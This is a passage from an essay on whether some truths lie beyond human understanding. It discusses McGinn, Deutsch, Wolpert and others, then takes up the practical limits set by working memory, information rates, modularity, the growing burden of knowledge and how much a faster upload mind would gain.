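The comparison with magic works against only some believers in closure. Someone who says that the weather is due to something incomprehensible is giving a fake explanation. Rees said only that something incomprehensible might exist, without using it to explain anything, and a claim can be true even if it is useless as an explanation. Deutsch told Patel that his own view is a philosophical theory that no experiment could refute, and that he cannot prove each case of supposed insolubility wrong. His demand for reasons is fair, but someone could meet it, and McGinn has tried.

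### The case for closure

Chomsky distinguishes problems, which human minds could solve even if nobody has yet, from mysteries, which they could never solve. *Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure* (Vlerick and Boudry, 2017) gives three conditions for a mystery. First, the obstacle must lie in the mind. Being beyond the edge of the visible universe does not make something a mystery, because a cleverer being in the same place could not observe it either. Second, the obstacle must hold in principle. Third, it must be complete, so that no true theory of the thing is available to that mind.

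Chomsky considers it a truism that human understanding has limits, since the abilities people use in science are part of their biology. Fodor argues more generally, according to *The end of science?* (Boudry, Vlerick and Edis, 2020), that any finite cognitive system has a built-in structure that restricts the thoughts it can have. On this view, the limits do not depend on evolution in particular, and a designed mind or a much larger one would also be unable to have some thoughts.

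But having a definite structure does not by itself put any truth out of reach. A universal computer has a very simple structure, yet it can run every program that any other computer can run. Vlerick (2017), in *How Our Biology Constrains Our Science*, likewise objects that people often infer that human minds are closed to parts of the world from the claim that biology constrains science. To establish closure, someone has to identify a truth and show how the structure of the mind prevents us from understanding it.

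In *Can We Solve the Mind-Body Problem?* (1989), McGinn defines a type of mind as cognitively closed to a property or theory if its procedures for forming concepts cannot extend to a grasp of it. He supposes, for example, that monkeys are cognitively closed to electrons. He then argues that some natural property of the brain explains how it produces conscious experience, but that people can never form a concept of that property.

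McGinn thinks people could look for this property by examining either their own experience or the brain. Introspection reveals what an experience is like but not how it depends on the brain. The senses present the brain as parts arranged in space, and he does not believe that any such arrangement could explain why the whole is conscious.

McGinn accepts that people can form concepts of things they cannot perceive. They formed the concept of a molecule, for example, before anyone had seen one. He argues that they did so by imagining very small versions of ordinary objects, and that concepts of unobservable things always resemble in kind the observations that led to them. On this view, scientists need only more physical concepts to explain physical data about the brain, so they have no reason to introduce the property that links the brain to consciousness.

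McGinn also argues that even if people could explain how their own brains produce experience, they could not explain how a bat's brain produces the experience of echolocation. A full theory would have to include a concept of that experience, which people cannot form because they have never had the experience themselves.

McGinn calls closure "relative" if some other kind of mind could solve the problem and "absolute" if no possible mind could. An armadillo is relatively closed to arithmetic, since people can do it. He leaves open which sort applies to consciousness, but he says larger frontal lobes would not help human descendants understand it if they still formed their concepts from perception and introspection.

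If McGinn is right, extra memory and speed would not be enough, so he gives Deutsch the kind of reason that Deutsch asks for. The weak point in his argument is probably the step from data to concepts. McGinn considers introspection and brain research separately, and concludes that studying the brain alone will not reveal the link between brain and consciousness. But researchers can also combine the two by recording a person's brain activity while the person describes the experience. A theory relating the recordings to the descriptions would have to mention consciousness, because consciousness is part of the data. McGinn may still be right that nobody will find such a theory, but his argument about purely physical data does not show it.

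### Wolpert on language and mathematics

In *What can we know about that which we cannot even imagine?*, David Wolpert (2022) considers concepts that people do not know they lack. He compares people with ants and single-celled paramecia. A paramecium cannot answer questions about physics, or even conceive of a question. Wolpert asks whether understanding reality might require something that is as basic as questions and answers but that people are equally unable to imagine.

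He supports the idea partly with an argument from evolution. Brains use a great deal of energy for their weight, so natural selection should have given people only the mental abilities whose benefits on the savanna outweighed the energy they used. He adds a statistical argument that he admits is crude. None of the billions of other species that have lived on Earth could fully understand reality. Laplace's rule of succession says that if all *n* cases so far have had some feature, the probability that the next case will have it is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). By this rule, with a billion species, the chance that human beings are the exception is about one in a billion.

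The same calculation gives wrong answers about abilities that people are known to have. None of those billions of species could do calculus, so Laplace's rule would make it nearly certain that people cannot either. The rule is reliable only if the next case resembles the earlier ones, and humans are the only species that has produced any science.

Wolpert's more interesting argument starts from the form of mathematics. Every mathematical statement is a finite string of symbols from a finite alphabet, and every proof is a finite sequence of such statements. Human speech has the same form. Wolpert suspects that people write mathematics this way because they talk this way, and that they fail to notice whatever does not fit. Some writers consider it fortunate that human language can express formal logic, and therefore the laws of nature. An ant that could describe the world only in pheromone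 trails might think itself equally fortunate, because it would not notice what the trails left out. The simplicity of category theory, which unifies most of mathematics using only objects and the arrows between them, may likewise come from the simplicity of the people who made the mathematics.

Finite strings cannot describe everything. There are infinitely many of them, but they can be numbered one, two, three and so on. The mathematician Georg Cantor proved that the points on a line cannot be numbered this way, because there are too many. Most points on a line therefore have no finite description that picks them out. Nobody knows whether nature ever depends on such points. Physicists measure with limited precision, and finite strings have been enough to describe every measurement so far.

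Wolpert and Deutsch disagree most sharply on this question. Turing proved that no program can tell, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. Wolpert describes machines with an "oracle", an imaginary device that supplies the answer. Such a machine could solve problems that no ordinary computer can, but it would have its own stopping problem, which only a stronger oracle could solve, and so on without end. If a mind had an oracle, people could not match it, however much memory they added. But if Deutsch's first premise is right and all physical processes are computable, nature contains no oracles and no such minds. Nobody has ever found an oracle, but physics is still incomplete. Deutsch told Patel that physicists have no idea what happens over times shorter than about 10⁻⁴² seconds.

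Wolpert only partly answers the question in his title. People can already describe some things they cannot hold in their minds. Logicians, for instance, study infinitely long sentences by writing finite ones about them. He says that such work lets people refer to the unfamiliar mathematics without grasping it. To find out whether there is more that people cannot even refer to, he suggests building computers more powerful than Turing's, attaching devices to brains, or learning to talk to whales or extraterrestrials. He also expects people to have cleverer successors within 50 to 100 years, either organisms that people have redesigned or artificial intelligences, and proposes asking them.

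The successors could say yes, but people could not follow the details and would have little reason to believe them. People could still test the claim indirectly. Wolpert remarks that some of what people now call random might be predictable to a more capable mind. If the successors regularly predicted events that are unpredictable according to human science, people would have good evidence that there was something to understand, even if they never understood it.

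### Whether computing is understanding

Deutsch argues from what a brain can compute to what a person can understand, but these may be different. The philosopher John Searle imagined a man in a room who answers questions in Chinese by following a rulebook, without knowing what any of the symbols mean. Searle meant to show that running a program is not enough for understanding. Many philosophers reply that the whole system of man, rulebook and paper understands Chinese, but even they do not usually say that the man does.

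Universal computers can also be very simple. In the mathematician John Conway's Game of Life, cells on a grid switch on or off depending on how many of their neighbours are on. With a suitable starting pattern, the grid can carry out any computation, which makes it universal in Turing's sense, but it presumably understands nothing. So a brain's universality cannot be what enables people to understand things.

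Deutsch's argument needs the premise about explanations, and his remarks about apes show how much depends on it. He told Patel that intricate changes to an ape's neurons could probably give it a fully human intellect, since he guesses that its brain has enough memory. The result, he said, would be a person inside deficient hardware. The changes would have replaced the ape with a person who could learn quantum theory, so nobody would say that the ape had learned it.

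Suppose an alien understands a theory that no human has ever grasped. If physical processes are computable, a human brain with enough added memory could run the alien's mind as a program, but the alien would then be the one who understands the theory. To show that the original person could understand it, Deutsch needs to show that this person could get from their current thoughts to the theory step by step while remaining the same thinker. Computability does not guarantee that such steps exist.

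The premise about explanations is supported mainly by the history of science, in which people have repeatedly come to understand things that once seemed incomprehensible. This is substantial evidence, and no other animal has a comparable history. But the history of science, like the record of past inventions, contains only the successes.

### Dogs, chimpanzees and language

The comparison with animals persuades many people that some things are beyond human understanding. A dog can live in a house full of books without suspecting that they contain information, and no amount of training will teach it about prime numbers. Human brains evolved from simpler brains by the same process as dogs' brains, so it would be odd if humans were the first species able to understand everything.

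It would be less odd if understanding had a threshold. Boudry and colleagues compare animals to adding machines and people to universal computers. An adding machine can only add, and a bigger one can only add bigger numbers. Universal computers have similar parts, and the early ones descended from adding machines, but a universal computer can carry out any computation for which it has time and memory. If language was a threshold of this kind, dogs are below it, and their inability to understand prime numbers is little evidence of what creatures above it can't understand.

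Mathematicians have good evidence that computation has a threshold beyond which a more sophisticated machine cannot solve any additional kinds of problems. In the 1930s Turing and others defined computation in several very different ways, and all the definitions covered exactly the same problems. Nobody has shown anything comparable for understanding. Language may have been the last threshold, or there may be another above it. If there is, people would not know what they were missing, just as a dog does not.

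The animal comparison also hides a difference between people and animals such as dogs and chimpanzees. A chimpanzee that cannot understand quantum theory is not puzzled by it. People can often tell that something needs explaining, write down what they know about it, and try one idea after another. This gives them a starting point that animals lack, though McGinn points out that a creature might recognise a problem and still be unable to form the concepts that would solve it. His example is a mind whose ideas are all copies of things it has perceived. Such a mind might wonder about the physical world all its life without arriving at the idea of an atom.

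Boudry and colleagues tell a story that should make anyone cautious about predicting such limits. Extraterrestrial anthropologists visit Earth 40,000 years ago and observe creatures adapted to medium-sized objects, low speeds and weak gravity. They report that these creatures will never understand curved space-time or quantum mechanics unless their biology changes. Human biology has not changed much since, yet physicists now teach both subjects. Someone who had inferred such limits from the conditions in which the brain evolved would have been wrong about both. The same reasoning may be right about other things, but it evidently provides no way to identify them.

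The comparison with dogs makes it reasonable to suspect that human understanding has limits, but it is fairly weak evidence for them. Because there may be a threshold, the limits of dogs give us little reason to infer that humans have limits too, though the possibility of a threshold does not show that humans have none.

### Whether extra memory counts

A universal computer in the strict sense has unlimited memory. No brain has that, so a brain on its own is not universal. Deutsch accepts this but says that people can add more memory. Patel doubted that anyone could expand human memory and speed so easily.

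Even if people could extend their minds with more memory, Deutsch grants that the unextended mind was limited. How much that limit matters depends on where the added memory is kept. Turing based his machine on a clerk with a pencil and as much paper as he needs. The clerk works on a few symbols at a time and keeps everything else on the page. People can extend their memory this way while their minds remain human-scale, and this is enough to follow any proof one line at a time.

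Working through a proof on paper may not be enough to understand it. Someone who has checked ten thousand lines and found no mistake knows that the theorem is true but may have no idea why. Seeing why often means holding several parts in mind together and noticing how they fit. Working memory holds only a few items, so people usually manage by packing many details into one new concept and then thinking with that. Paper is enough if every explanation can be packed into small enough pieces, but nobody has proved that this is always possible.

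The alternative is to enlarge the mind itself. Enough extra internal memory would turn a human-scale mind into a larger one, and anything the larger mind understood would not show that a human-scale mind could understand it. Deutsch could reply that the person is still the same person. Children grow up to understand things that were beyond them at five, and nobody concludes that they were closed to those things. This is a reasonable way to talk about people, but it changes the universality claim to say that everything explicable is within the reach of human beings or whatever they can turn themselves into. The wider reading of Bostrom's completion conjecture makes the same allowance by counting the minds that people could build.

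Physics may limit the extensions too. If Krauss and Starkman are right that a civilisation can process at most about 10¹²⁰ bits, an explanation that takes more than this to find is out of reach for everyone. When Patel asked about the universe's finite supply of matter, Deutsch answered that theories of cosmology change about once a decade and that he would guess there is no such limit. He added that such a limit would come from the universe, not from a defect in human minds. That is true, but the limit would still stop people from finding the explanation.

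### Having a theory and grasping it

Boudry, Vlerick and their colleagues think much of the dispute comes from using "understand" in two senses. People have representational access to some part of the world if they can produce an accurate theory of it. They have imaginative access if they can also grasp the theory intuitively. A tesseract, the four-dimensional equivalent of a cube, shows the difference. Mathematicians can prove that it has 16 corners, 32 edges and 24 square faces, but probably none of them can picture it the way they can picture a cube.

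People can understand a false theory well or an accurate one poorly. Vlerick and Boudry point out that medieval astronomers understood Ptolemy's system, in which the Sun goes round the Earth, perfectly well, though it was false. Quantum mechanics may be the opposite case, since it makes extremely accurate predictions but few if any physicists find it intuitive. Horgan takes its strangeness as a sign that physics is reaching the limits of the mind, while Boudry and colleagues think it shows that physics can continue despite the strangeness.

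McGinn claims that people can never find the true theory of consciousness, and his evidence is how bewildering they find the subject. Vlerick and Boudry object that this bewilderment shows at most that people would not grasp the theory intuitively if they had it.

Vlerick and Boudry's criticism is fair to part of McGinn's argument. When he says that no visible property of the brain could explain consciousness, he asks readers to imagine one and expects them to fail. The criticism is less fair to his claim about how people form new concepts, which is about finding a theory. McGinn also considered whether someone could have the right theory and still be mystified. He wrote in 1989 that he did not think people would still be puzzled if God gave them the missing concept.

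Boudry and colleagues also object that believers in closure consider only a single brain without equipment. People cannot see ultraviolet light, but they have built instruments that detect it. Nobody could work out the behaviour of the climate in their head, so researchers use equations and computers. Probably no physicist understands every detail of the discovery of the Higgs boson, but the physicists involved understand it between them. Intuition also improves with practice. Beginners in quantum mechanics can only trust the mathematics, while experts often sense that an answer is wrong before calculating it.

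Because people can combine these aids in endless ways, Boudry and colleagues argue that anyone who thinks some things are beyond human understanding in principle must show that no possible combination, including future ones, would help. They expect the real limit on science to be that each step takes more effort than the last, though none is impossible.

Nobody could meet such a demanding standard of proof. Demanding it is a good reply to McGinn, who claims to know that consciousness is out of reach, but not to Rees, who says only that some things might be. Boudry and colleagues accept that they cannot rule this out. On the point about tools, Wolpert agrees that writing, mathematics and technology have enormously increased people's original abilities, but doubts that they have added any wholly new kind of ability. An ultraviolet detector turns its readings into a picture that people can see,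 and a climate model gives its results in numbers and maps. If some truth could not be put into any form that people can understand, such tools would not convey it.

### What remains for technology

Engineers mostly need the representational kind of access. They can design a laser with the equations of quantum mechanics whether or not they can picture what the equations describe. The truths that McGinn thinks are closed to people also have little to do with most engineering. He later added free will, the self and meaning to his list, and people could probably build almost anything without settling those. The mind itself is an exception. If McGinn is right, people might one day copy a brain in software without ever being able to tell whether the copy was conscious or explain why.

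If Deutsch is right instead, the nature of the human mind does not put any technology out of reach. But he claims this only for people with unlimited time and memory. He mentioned to Patel the travelling salesman problem, which is to find the shortest route through a number of cities. With 100 cities there are about 5 × 10¹⁵⁵ possible round trips. Lloyd's one-kilogram laptop, working at the physical limit of 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations per second, would need some 10¹⁰⁵ seconds to check them all, and the universe is only about 4 × 10¹⁷ seconds old. Mathematicians have found far better methods than checking every route, and have solved cases with tens of thousands of cities. Universality implies that people can understand such a method once it exists, but not that they will find one soon or that every hard problem has one.

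Patel also asked why research seems to have become less productive over the past fifty years. Deutsch blamed mistakes in academic culture that people could undo, and said that people with unlimited horizons could still fail to make progress, or begin to decline tomorrow. Boudry and colleagues' swamp would produce much the same slowdown for a different reason. To predict what people will have built by the year 3000, a forecaster needs to know how fast they will make progress and what they will be willing to give up for it, and neither follows from explanatory universality. Deutsch gave the example of his friend Brett Hall, who would like to speak Mandarin. Nothing about Hall's brain prevents him from learning it, but Deutsch expects that he never will, because he does not want it enough to do the work.

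## What memory, lifespan and communication put out of human reach in practice

Even if explanatory universality is true, people will understand only as much as they have time to learn. The US Foreign Service Institute allows its students about 2,200 hours of classes to learn Mandarin, which is more than a year of full-time work. Someone who works 2,000 hours a year for forty years has 80,000 hours, so Brett Hall could learn Mandarin if he gave up something else. A scientist has the same 80,000 hours to learn a field and then add to it.

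### Four chunks and ten bits a second

The psychologist George Miller suggested in 1956 that people can hold about seven items in mind at once. Cowan (2000), in *The magical number 4 in short-term memory*, argued that the true figure is three to five. He relied on experiments that prevent tricks such as rehearsal, either by showing more items than anyone has time to rehearse or by making the subject repeat a single word while memorising.

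The limit applies to chunks, which Cowan defines as collections of concepts strongly associated with one another and much more weakly associated with the other chunks in use. The letters FBICBSIBMIRS are twelve items to someone who sees no pattern in them, but someone who notices the FBI, CBS, IBM and the IRS can hold them in memory as four chunks.

Superbia-Guimarães and Cowan (2026), in *Colors, characters, locations, and shapes*, still put the limit of working memory at three or four items, and describe how chunks might stretch it. Working memory may hold only pointers to contents in long-term memory, and each pointer would take up one place however much it led to. In earlier experiments they review, people who could not rehearse recalled about three chunks, whether each chunk was a single word or a pair of words they had learned.

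Not everyone accepts a single number for memory capacity, and psychologists disagree about what to count. According to *The Relation Between Memory Speed and Capacity*, people can recall about eight digits or six words, but only one or two drawings of shaded cubes. The disputed numbers are all small, though, compared with the hundred parts in a modest machine.

Information also enters and leaves a mind slowly. In *Different languages, similar encoding efficiency*, Coupé, Oh and colleagues (2019) measured how fast speech conveys information in 17 languages. They had ten native speakers of each language read 15 short texts aloud, then multiplied the number of syllables per second by the average information in a syllable. A syllable carries less information when a listener can more easily predict it from the one before. Spanish speakers produce more syllables per second than Vietnamese speakers,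 but each syllable carries less information. All the languages conveyed roughly 39 bits per second.

In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, Zheng and Meister (2024) estimate the information rate of human behaviour in general at about 10 bits per second. A fast typist produces ten characters a second, and English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit. A champion at solving a Rubik's cube blindfolded first inspects it for about 5.5 seconds to identify which of 2⁶⁵ arrangements it is in, a rate of nearly 12 bits per second. The same method gives 13 bits per second for listening to a talk in English. This is a third of Coupé and colleagues' figure, probably because people can predict English much better from a whole passage than from one preceding syllable.

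These rates measure how much a person determines about the outcome of a task each second. As *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) explains, they count which key a person presses but not how hard. They also leave out the thinking behind the choice, so a chess player who considers for twenty minutes and then picks one of thirty legal moves has conveyed about five bits. The neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei objected in The New York Times (2024) that the rate would be far higher if it included the unconscious control of the body. He is probably right, but people do not use that unconscious control to pass on physics.

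Zheng and Meister use their rate to estimate how much a person can learn in a lifetime. Someone who memorised at a champion's pace for a hundred years, without sleeping, would take in less than 4 gigabytes. At 10 bits per second, the scientist's 80,000 hours come to about 360 megabytes. The brain's synapses could hold up to 50 terabytes if every combination of their strengths were usable, so a human-scale mind seems to run out of time to learn long before it runs out of storage. The comparison is rough, since it assumes that nothing important is learned without deliberate perception, but the 50 terabytes of storage is more than ten thousand times the 4 gigabytes learned.

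### How people get round the limits

People design aircraft with the same few places in working memory, so they evidently have ways around the limit. One way is chunking, and chunks can contain other chunks. An electronic engineer can think of an amplifier as one thing, although it contains many transistors, each with its own physics. Abstraction works similarly for general statements. In *What If We Had Bigger Brains?*, Wolfram gives the example of "big cats", a concept that lets people say once what they would otherwise have to say separately about tigers, lions and others. But chunks have to be learned, and the engineer spent years of her working life learning hers.

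Writing lets people work with more than they can hold in memory. Most people lose track of the grammatical sentence "The mouse the cat the dog chased ate was old" because they have to keep three unfinished clauses in mind, but with a pencil they can sort it out in a few seconds. They still have to read what is written down, however, and storing more knowledge does not speed up reading, which Zheng and Meister put at 28 to 45 bits per second.

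The third way is to split a problem into parts that people can work on almost separately. In *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962), the economist and computer scientist Herbert Simon observed that complex systems are often hierarchies, such as cells within tissues within organs. He called a system nearly decomposable if the interactions between its subsystems are weak but not negligible. Someone studying one subsystem can then ignore most of what happens inside the others.

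Simon illustrated the advantage with two watchmakers whose watches each have 1,000 parts. Tempus assembles his in one go, and if the telephone rings, the unfinished watch falls to pieces. Hora builds stable subassemblies of ten parts, joins ten of those into a larger one, and makes the watch from ten larger ones. If there is a one in a hundred chance of an interruption each time they add a part, Tempus finishes 44 watches per million attempts. Simon calculated that Tempus takes about 4,000 times as long per watch as Hora. However, he counted only five parts per attempt for Hora, when nine attempts in ten run to the full ten parts. Correcting this reduces the ratio to about 2,000.

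The same arithmetic applies to understanding a design. Suppose a machine has 100 parts and any part might affect any other. The designer has to consider all 100 × 99 / 2 = 4,950 pairs. Now suppose the machine splits into ten modules of ten parts, and any two modules affect each other only through one simple interface, such as a standard plug.

| | One block of 100 parts | Ten modules of ten parts |
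|---|---|---|
| Interactions within modules | – | 10 × 45 = 450 |
| Interfaces between modules | – | 45 |
| Total to consider | 4,950 | 495 |
| For an engineer working on one module | – | 45 + 9 = 54 |

If each interaction took a day to check, one person would need about twenty years for the undivided machine and two for the modular one. Ten engineers could split the work on the modular machine and finish in a few months. The work on the undivided machine would be harder to split, because one engineer's change might affect any other's work.

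### When a system will not split

Counting pairs understates the difficulty, because effects can depend on many parts together. Suppose that each of the 100 parts comes in two versions and the designer wants the best combination. If the modules are independent, she can try all 1,024 combinations within each of the ten modules and keep the best. This takes 10,240 tests, or under three hours at one test per second. If the best version of each part depends on all the others, there are 2¹⁰⁰ combinations, or about 1.3 × 10³⁰, and testing them at the same speed would take 4 × 10²² years.

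That search is physically possible. Lloyd's one-kilogram laptop could perform a trillion operations on each combination and still finish in a few billionths of a second. So a machine built from the best combination could be well within physical limits but far beyond what people could find by trial.

People rarely search blindly. Another of Simon's examples is a safe with ten dials, each with a hundred settings. A burglar without clues has to try, on average, half of the 10²⁰ combinations. If the lock is defective and each dial clicks at the right setting, he needs only about fifty turns per dial, or 500 in all, because he can solve each dial separately. Much of science consists of finding clues that divide a problem in this way, and nobody can tell beforehand whether a given problem has any.

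Repairs also multiply in a system that cannot be split into separate parts. Suppose that changing one part forces the designer to change *r* other parts on average, and each of those changes forces *r* more. The total number of changes is then 1 + *r* + *r*² + …, which equals 1/(1 − *r*) when *r* is below 1. She makes two changes if *r* is 0.5 and ten if it is 0.9. If *r* is 1 or more, the sum has no limit, and she may keep revising her earlier revisions without ever settling on a design. Good interfaces keep *r* low, but even things that people have built do not always have them. Konrad Hinsen writes on his blog that the layered structure Simon described is uncommon in software.

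Nature need not be modular either. Simon thought that complex systems without a hierarchy might "to a considerable extent escape our observation and our understanding", because working out how they behave would take more memory and calculation than people have. If he was right, science would have succeeded mostly with systems that can be split into parts and studied separately. Hossenfelder gives a related example. Most particle physicists believe that the properties of molecules follow in principle from the standard theory of particles, but nobody is close to deriving all of them, let alone biology or psychology. Chemists can do their work anyway because they can ignore nearly everything that happens inside an atomic nucleus.

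### The research community as a collective mind

No one invented the microprocessor alone. The economist Benjamin Jones (2008) recounts its invention in *The Burden of Knowledge and the 'Death of the Renaissance Man'*, drawing on a history by Michael Malone. Ted Hoff had the idea and developed it with Stan Mazor, but neither knew how to turn their architecture into a working chip. Malone thinks that probably only one person in the world knew how, Federico Faggin, who joined them.

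A community of researchers can be thought of as a single mind with an enormous memory that pursues thousands of lines of thought at once. Zheng and Meister note that a person can pursue only one, and that even chess grandmasters consider possible moves one after another. But the community's members are very poorly connected. Zheng and Meister estimate that a single neuron in the cortex transmits about 10 bits per second, so speech, at 39 bits per second, carries about as much as four neurons. This comparison slightly undervalues speech, because speakers choose what to say and a neuron's signals mean nothing by themselves. Still, two people can combine what they know only very slowly, and each can follow only one conversation at a time.

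This matters most when the value lies in a connection between ideas. If a field has 100 ideas and ten specialists each know a different ten, only 450 of the 4,950 pairs of ideas are in one person's head. The other 4,500 are split between two people. This kind of division was an advantage in the modular machine, because the links between modules were few and simple. In research it may be a loss, because some of the best ideas come from connecting two things that nobody had connected before. A single mind that knew all 100 ideas might notice such a pair without looking for it, while two specialists would first have to suspect that they had something to discuss.

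In 1986 the information scientist Don Swanson noticed that fish oil might help patients with Raynaud's syndrome, who lose circulation in their fingers. One set of medical papers reported that fish oil makes blood less viscous, and another reported that these patients have unusually viscous blood. The two groups of researchers hardly cited each other, and no one had published the idea. Swanson made the connection because he had read both sets of papers. It was well within human understanding, and anyone could have made it after an afternoon with the right dozen papers.

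A larger example, from mathematics, is the classification of finite simple groups. A group is a collection of operations that can be combined and undone, such as the rotations of a cube. A finite simple group is one that does not break down into smaller groups, much as a prime number does not break down into smaller factors. The classification theorem lists them all: 18 infinite families and 26 exceptions, the largest of which has about 8 × 10⁵³ elements. About a hundred mathematicians proved it over several decades, in hundreds of articles totaling more than 10,000 pages.

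They could do this because a proof can be divided into parts that different people work on. A mathematician can use another's theorem by reading its statement, without going through the proof. The weakness is that everyone relies on parts they have not read. Daniel Gorenstein, who had led much of the work, announced in 1983 that the proof was complete, but one part, on what mathematicians call quasithin groups, existed only as an unfinished manuscript. Mathematicians used the theorem for two decades before Michael Aschbacher and Stephen Smith filled the gap in 2004, which took them more than 1,200 pages.

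Gorenstein, Richard Lyons and Ronald Solomon set out to rewrite the whole proof in one place. Gorenstein died in 1992, two years before the first volume came out, and the rewrite was still unfinished when the tenth appeared in 2023. Few people now understand the whole proof, and most of them are old.

At a page an hour, one person could read the proof's 10,000 pages in five years of full-time work. The community lacks people willing to do this, since a young mathematician who did would have little to publish at the end. Machines may come to do more of the checking, but a certificate that every line is correct would not give anyone an overview of the proof. A proof ten times as long would take fifty years to read, which is longer than a career. A community could still produce such a proof and check it piece by piece, but no human-scale mind would ever have read all of it.

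### Evidence that the frontier is harder to reach

Every researcher starts from nothing, however much the community already knows. *As Science Evolves* expresses the share of this knowledge that one person can learn as *Q*/*N*, where *Q* is the number of papers the person has time to learn and *N* is the number that exist. The share shrinks at the rate at which *N* grows, so if the number of papers grows by 4% a year, it halves every seventeen or eighteen years. The ratio understates how much of that knowledge a person can learn, because one good textbook can replace a thousand papers, and nobody has to read Newton's *Principia* to learn mechanics. Finding out whether the frontier really takes longer to reach therefore requires looking at what researchers do.

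Jones studied inventors using a database of 2.9 million US patents granted between 1963 and 1999. The 2.1 million patents from 1975 onwards name the inventors but do not give their ages, so he wrote a program to look them up on a website of public birth records. It found a unique match for 56,281 of the 224,152 inventors whose postal codes he had. He warns that the matched inventors are not a random sample.

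The average number of inventors per patent rose from 1.73 in 1975 to 2.33 at the end of the period. Teams grew in all 36 technological categories Jones examined, in companies and government, and in the United States and abroad. To measure specialisation, he looked at how often inventors who worked alone switched fields between one patent and the next, and found that they did so less and less. The age at first invention rose by 0.66 years per decade. Jones could measure this only among people who first appeared in the records after 1985, aged between 25 and 35, so a longer delay would not have shown up fully.

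The change looks bigger over a longer period. Jones (2010), in *Age and Great Invention*, found that Nobel prizewinners and other noted inventors began to produce major ideas about eight years later at the end of the twentieth century than at its start. They did not stay productive later in life to compensate, so their productive years have shrunk.

Jones also compared fields by how much knowledge lies behind their patents, which he measured by counting the patents each one cites, the patents those cite, and so on. Inventors in fields with more prior knowledge work in larger teams and specialise more narrowly. Unexpectedly, they are no older at their first invention than inventors in other fields. Jones explains this by people's choice of career. If one field required five more years of study for the same income, people would choose other fields, so a field with more to learn splits into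 narrower specialities instead of requiring longer study.

In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb (2020) measured research productivity, which they defined as a technology's growth rate divided by the number of researchers working on it. For computer chips, they used the growth rate from Moore's law, about 35% a year. They estimated the number of researchers by dividing semiconductor firms' research spending by the wages of highly skilled workers, so that higher pay would not look like more research. Between 1971 and 2014 the growth rate hardly changed, but the number of researchers needed to sustain it rose by a factor of 18. Research productivity therefore fell by the same factor, or nearly 7% a year.

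"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" found that research productivity had declined, at different rates, in work on crop yields and in several areas of medicine. Across the US economy, research effort had grown 23-fold since the 1930s while economic growth had, if anything, slowed. The paper estimates that research productivity in the economy halves about every thirteen years.

The result depends on counting progress in percentages. Intel's first microprocessor had 2,300 transistors, so the next doubling added 2,300 more. By 2014 a doubling added billions. With 18 times as many researchers, chips gained more than a million times as many transistors per year. Bloom and colleagues use percentages because the standard economic models assume that a constant number of researchers will produce constant percentage growth. Their evidence against that assumption is strong, but it is much weaker evidence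 that researchers are achieving less than they used to.

### More to learn, fewer ideas left, or poor institutions

Benjamin Jones attributes the trends to a "burden of knowledge", because researchers have more to learn and so start later, know a smaller part of the field and need more colleagues. Other economists think researchers are "fishing out" the available ideas, finding the easy ones first and leaving the harder ones. In Jones's model, the burden slows growth in much the same way as fishing-out does, so economists cannot distinguish the two explanations using figures for growth and the number of researchers. Deutsch told Patel that he blames academic culture instead.

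His evidence about individual inventors is stronger. A shortage of good ideas would not by itself explain why inventors work in larger teams where more knowledge lies behind each patent. Bad academic habits do not easily explain why teams also grew in companies, or why chip firms, which have a strong incentive to use researchers well, needed so many more of them. But teams may also have grown because travel and communication became cheaper, or because equipment became more expensive. People may start later partly because universities make them wait longer for a permanent post. These explanations can all be true, and I know of no published measurement of how much each contributes to the slowdown.

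Which of these explanations is right matters for minds unlike human ones. A mind that learned faster or lived longer would have less trouble with a burden of knowledge. If the ideas themselves are running out, a better mind would only use up the remaining ones sooner. Poor institutions could hold back any group of minds, but people could reform the institutions without changing anyone's brain.

In Martin Weitzman's *Recombinant Growth* (1998), new ideas come from combining old ones, as a plant breeder crosses existing varieties, and ideas do not run out. A hundred ideas make 4,950 pairs. If one pair in ten yields a new idea, the 495 new ideas bring the total to 595, which makes 176,715 pairs. A community that can examine 5,000 pairs a year finishes the first round in a year but needs more than thirty years for the second. The number of possible combinations soon outgrows any capacity to try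 them, and from then on growth depends on how much work people put into developing ideas.

Weitzman's model depends on the success rate not falling too far. If one pair in ten works at first but only one in a million later, more pairs may not help, and the result again resembles fishing-out. The model also assumes that someone can simply pick a pair and test it, but Swanson's case suggests that a pair may go unnoticed for years because its two halves are in different journals. Given both points, the shortage Weitzman describes is one of attention, and people can attend to only a few chunks of information at a time.

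A technology can take ever more effort to advance without having a ceiling. Suppose the first step takes a community one year, each further step takes twice as long as the last, and the number of researchers never grows. The community completes its tenth step after 1,023 years and its twentieth after about a million, but it never reaches a step it cannot take. Chips do have a physical ceiling, which physicists know about from the energy needed to switch a transistor. The amount the semiconductor industry spends on staff is no evidence of where that ceiling is.

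Anyone forecasting the next thousand years, however, can expect only nine steps from this community. Hossenfelder argues that a lack of progress can never prove that progress is impossible. She also points out that a civilisation may have to solve some problems to survive long enough to solve the others. If it solves one of those too slowly, it will never have a technology that was otherwise a million years away.

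## What running faster would change for a human-scale mind

Suppose that an upload has exactly the mind of the person it came from but runs 1,000 times faster than a brain. It would get through a million years of thought in a thousand years, a century in 36.5 days, and a scientist's whole career in about two weeks. It could read the 10,000-page classification of finite simple groups in less than two days, compared with five years for a human mathematician.

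Running faster adds nothing to *R*(*h*), the set of capabilities that human-scale minds could obtain with unlimited time, because unlimited time already covers any amount of thinking a faster mind could do. Speed only changes how much of *R*(*h*) they obtain by a given date.

How much more progress a speed-up brings depends on how quickly the problems get harder. The imaginary community whose every step takes twice as long as the last completes nine steps in a thousand years. At a speed-up of 1,000, it would fit a million years of work into the same period and complete nineteen steps. A second thousandfold speed-up would again add only ten steps, because 1,000 is about 2¹⁰.

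Running faster barely helps with some problems. Testing every combination of 100 interdependent parts at one test per second would take 4 × 10²² years. Testing a thousand times faster would still take 4 × 10¹⁹ years, about three billion times the age of the universe. The upload also still has only three or four places in working memory. It has far more time to pack details into chunks, but that does not help with an explanation that cannot be packed into small enough pieces.

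For an upload, longevity is a separate advantage from speed. No human career is long enough to read a proof ten times the length of the classification. An upload could finish it if software does not have to age or retire, and its speed would let it finish in eighteen days.

### A dog's mind at high speed

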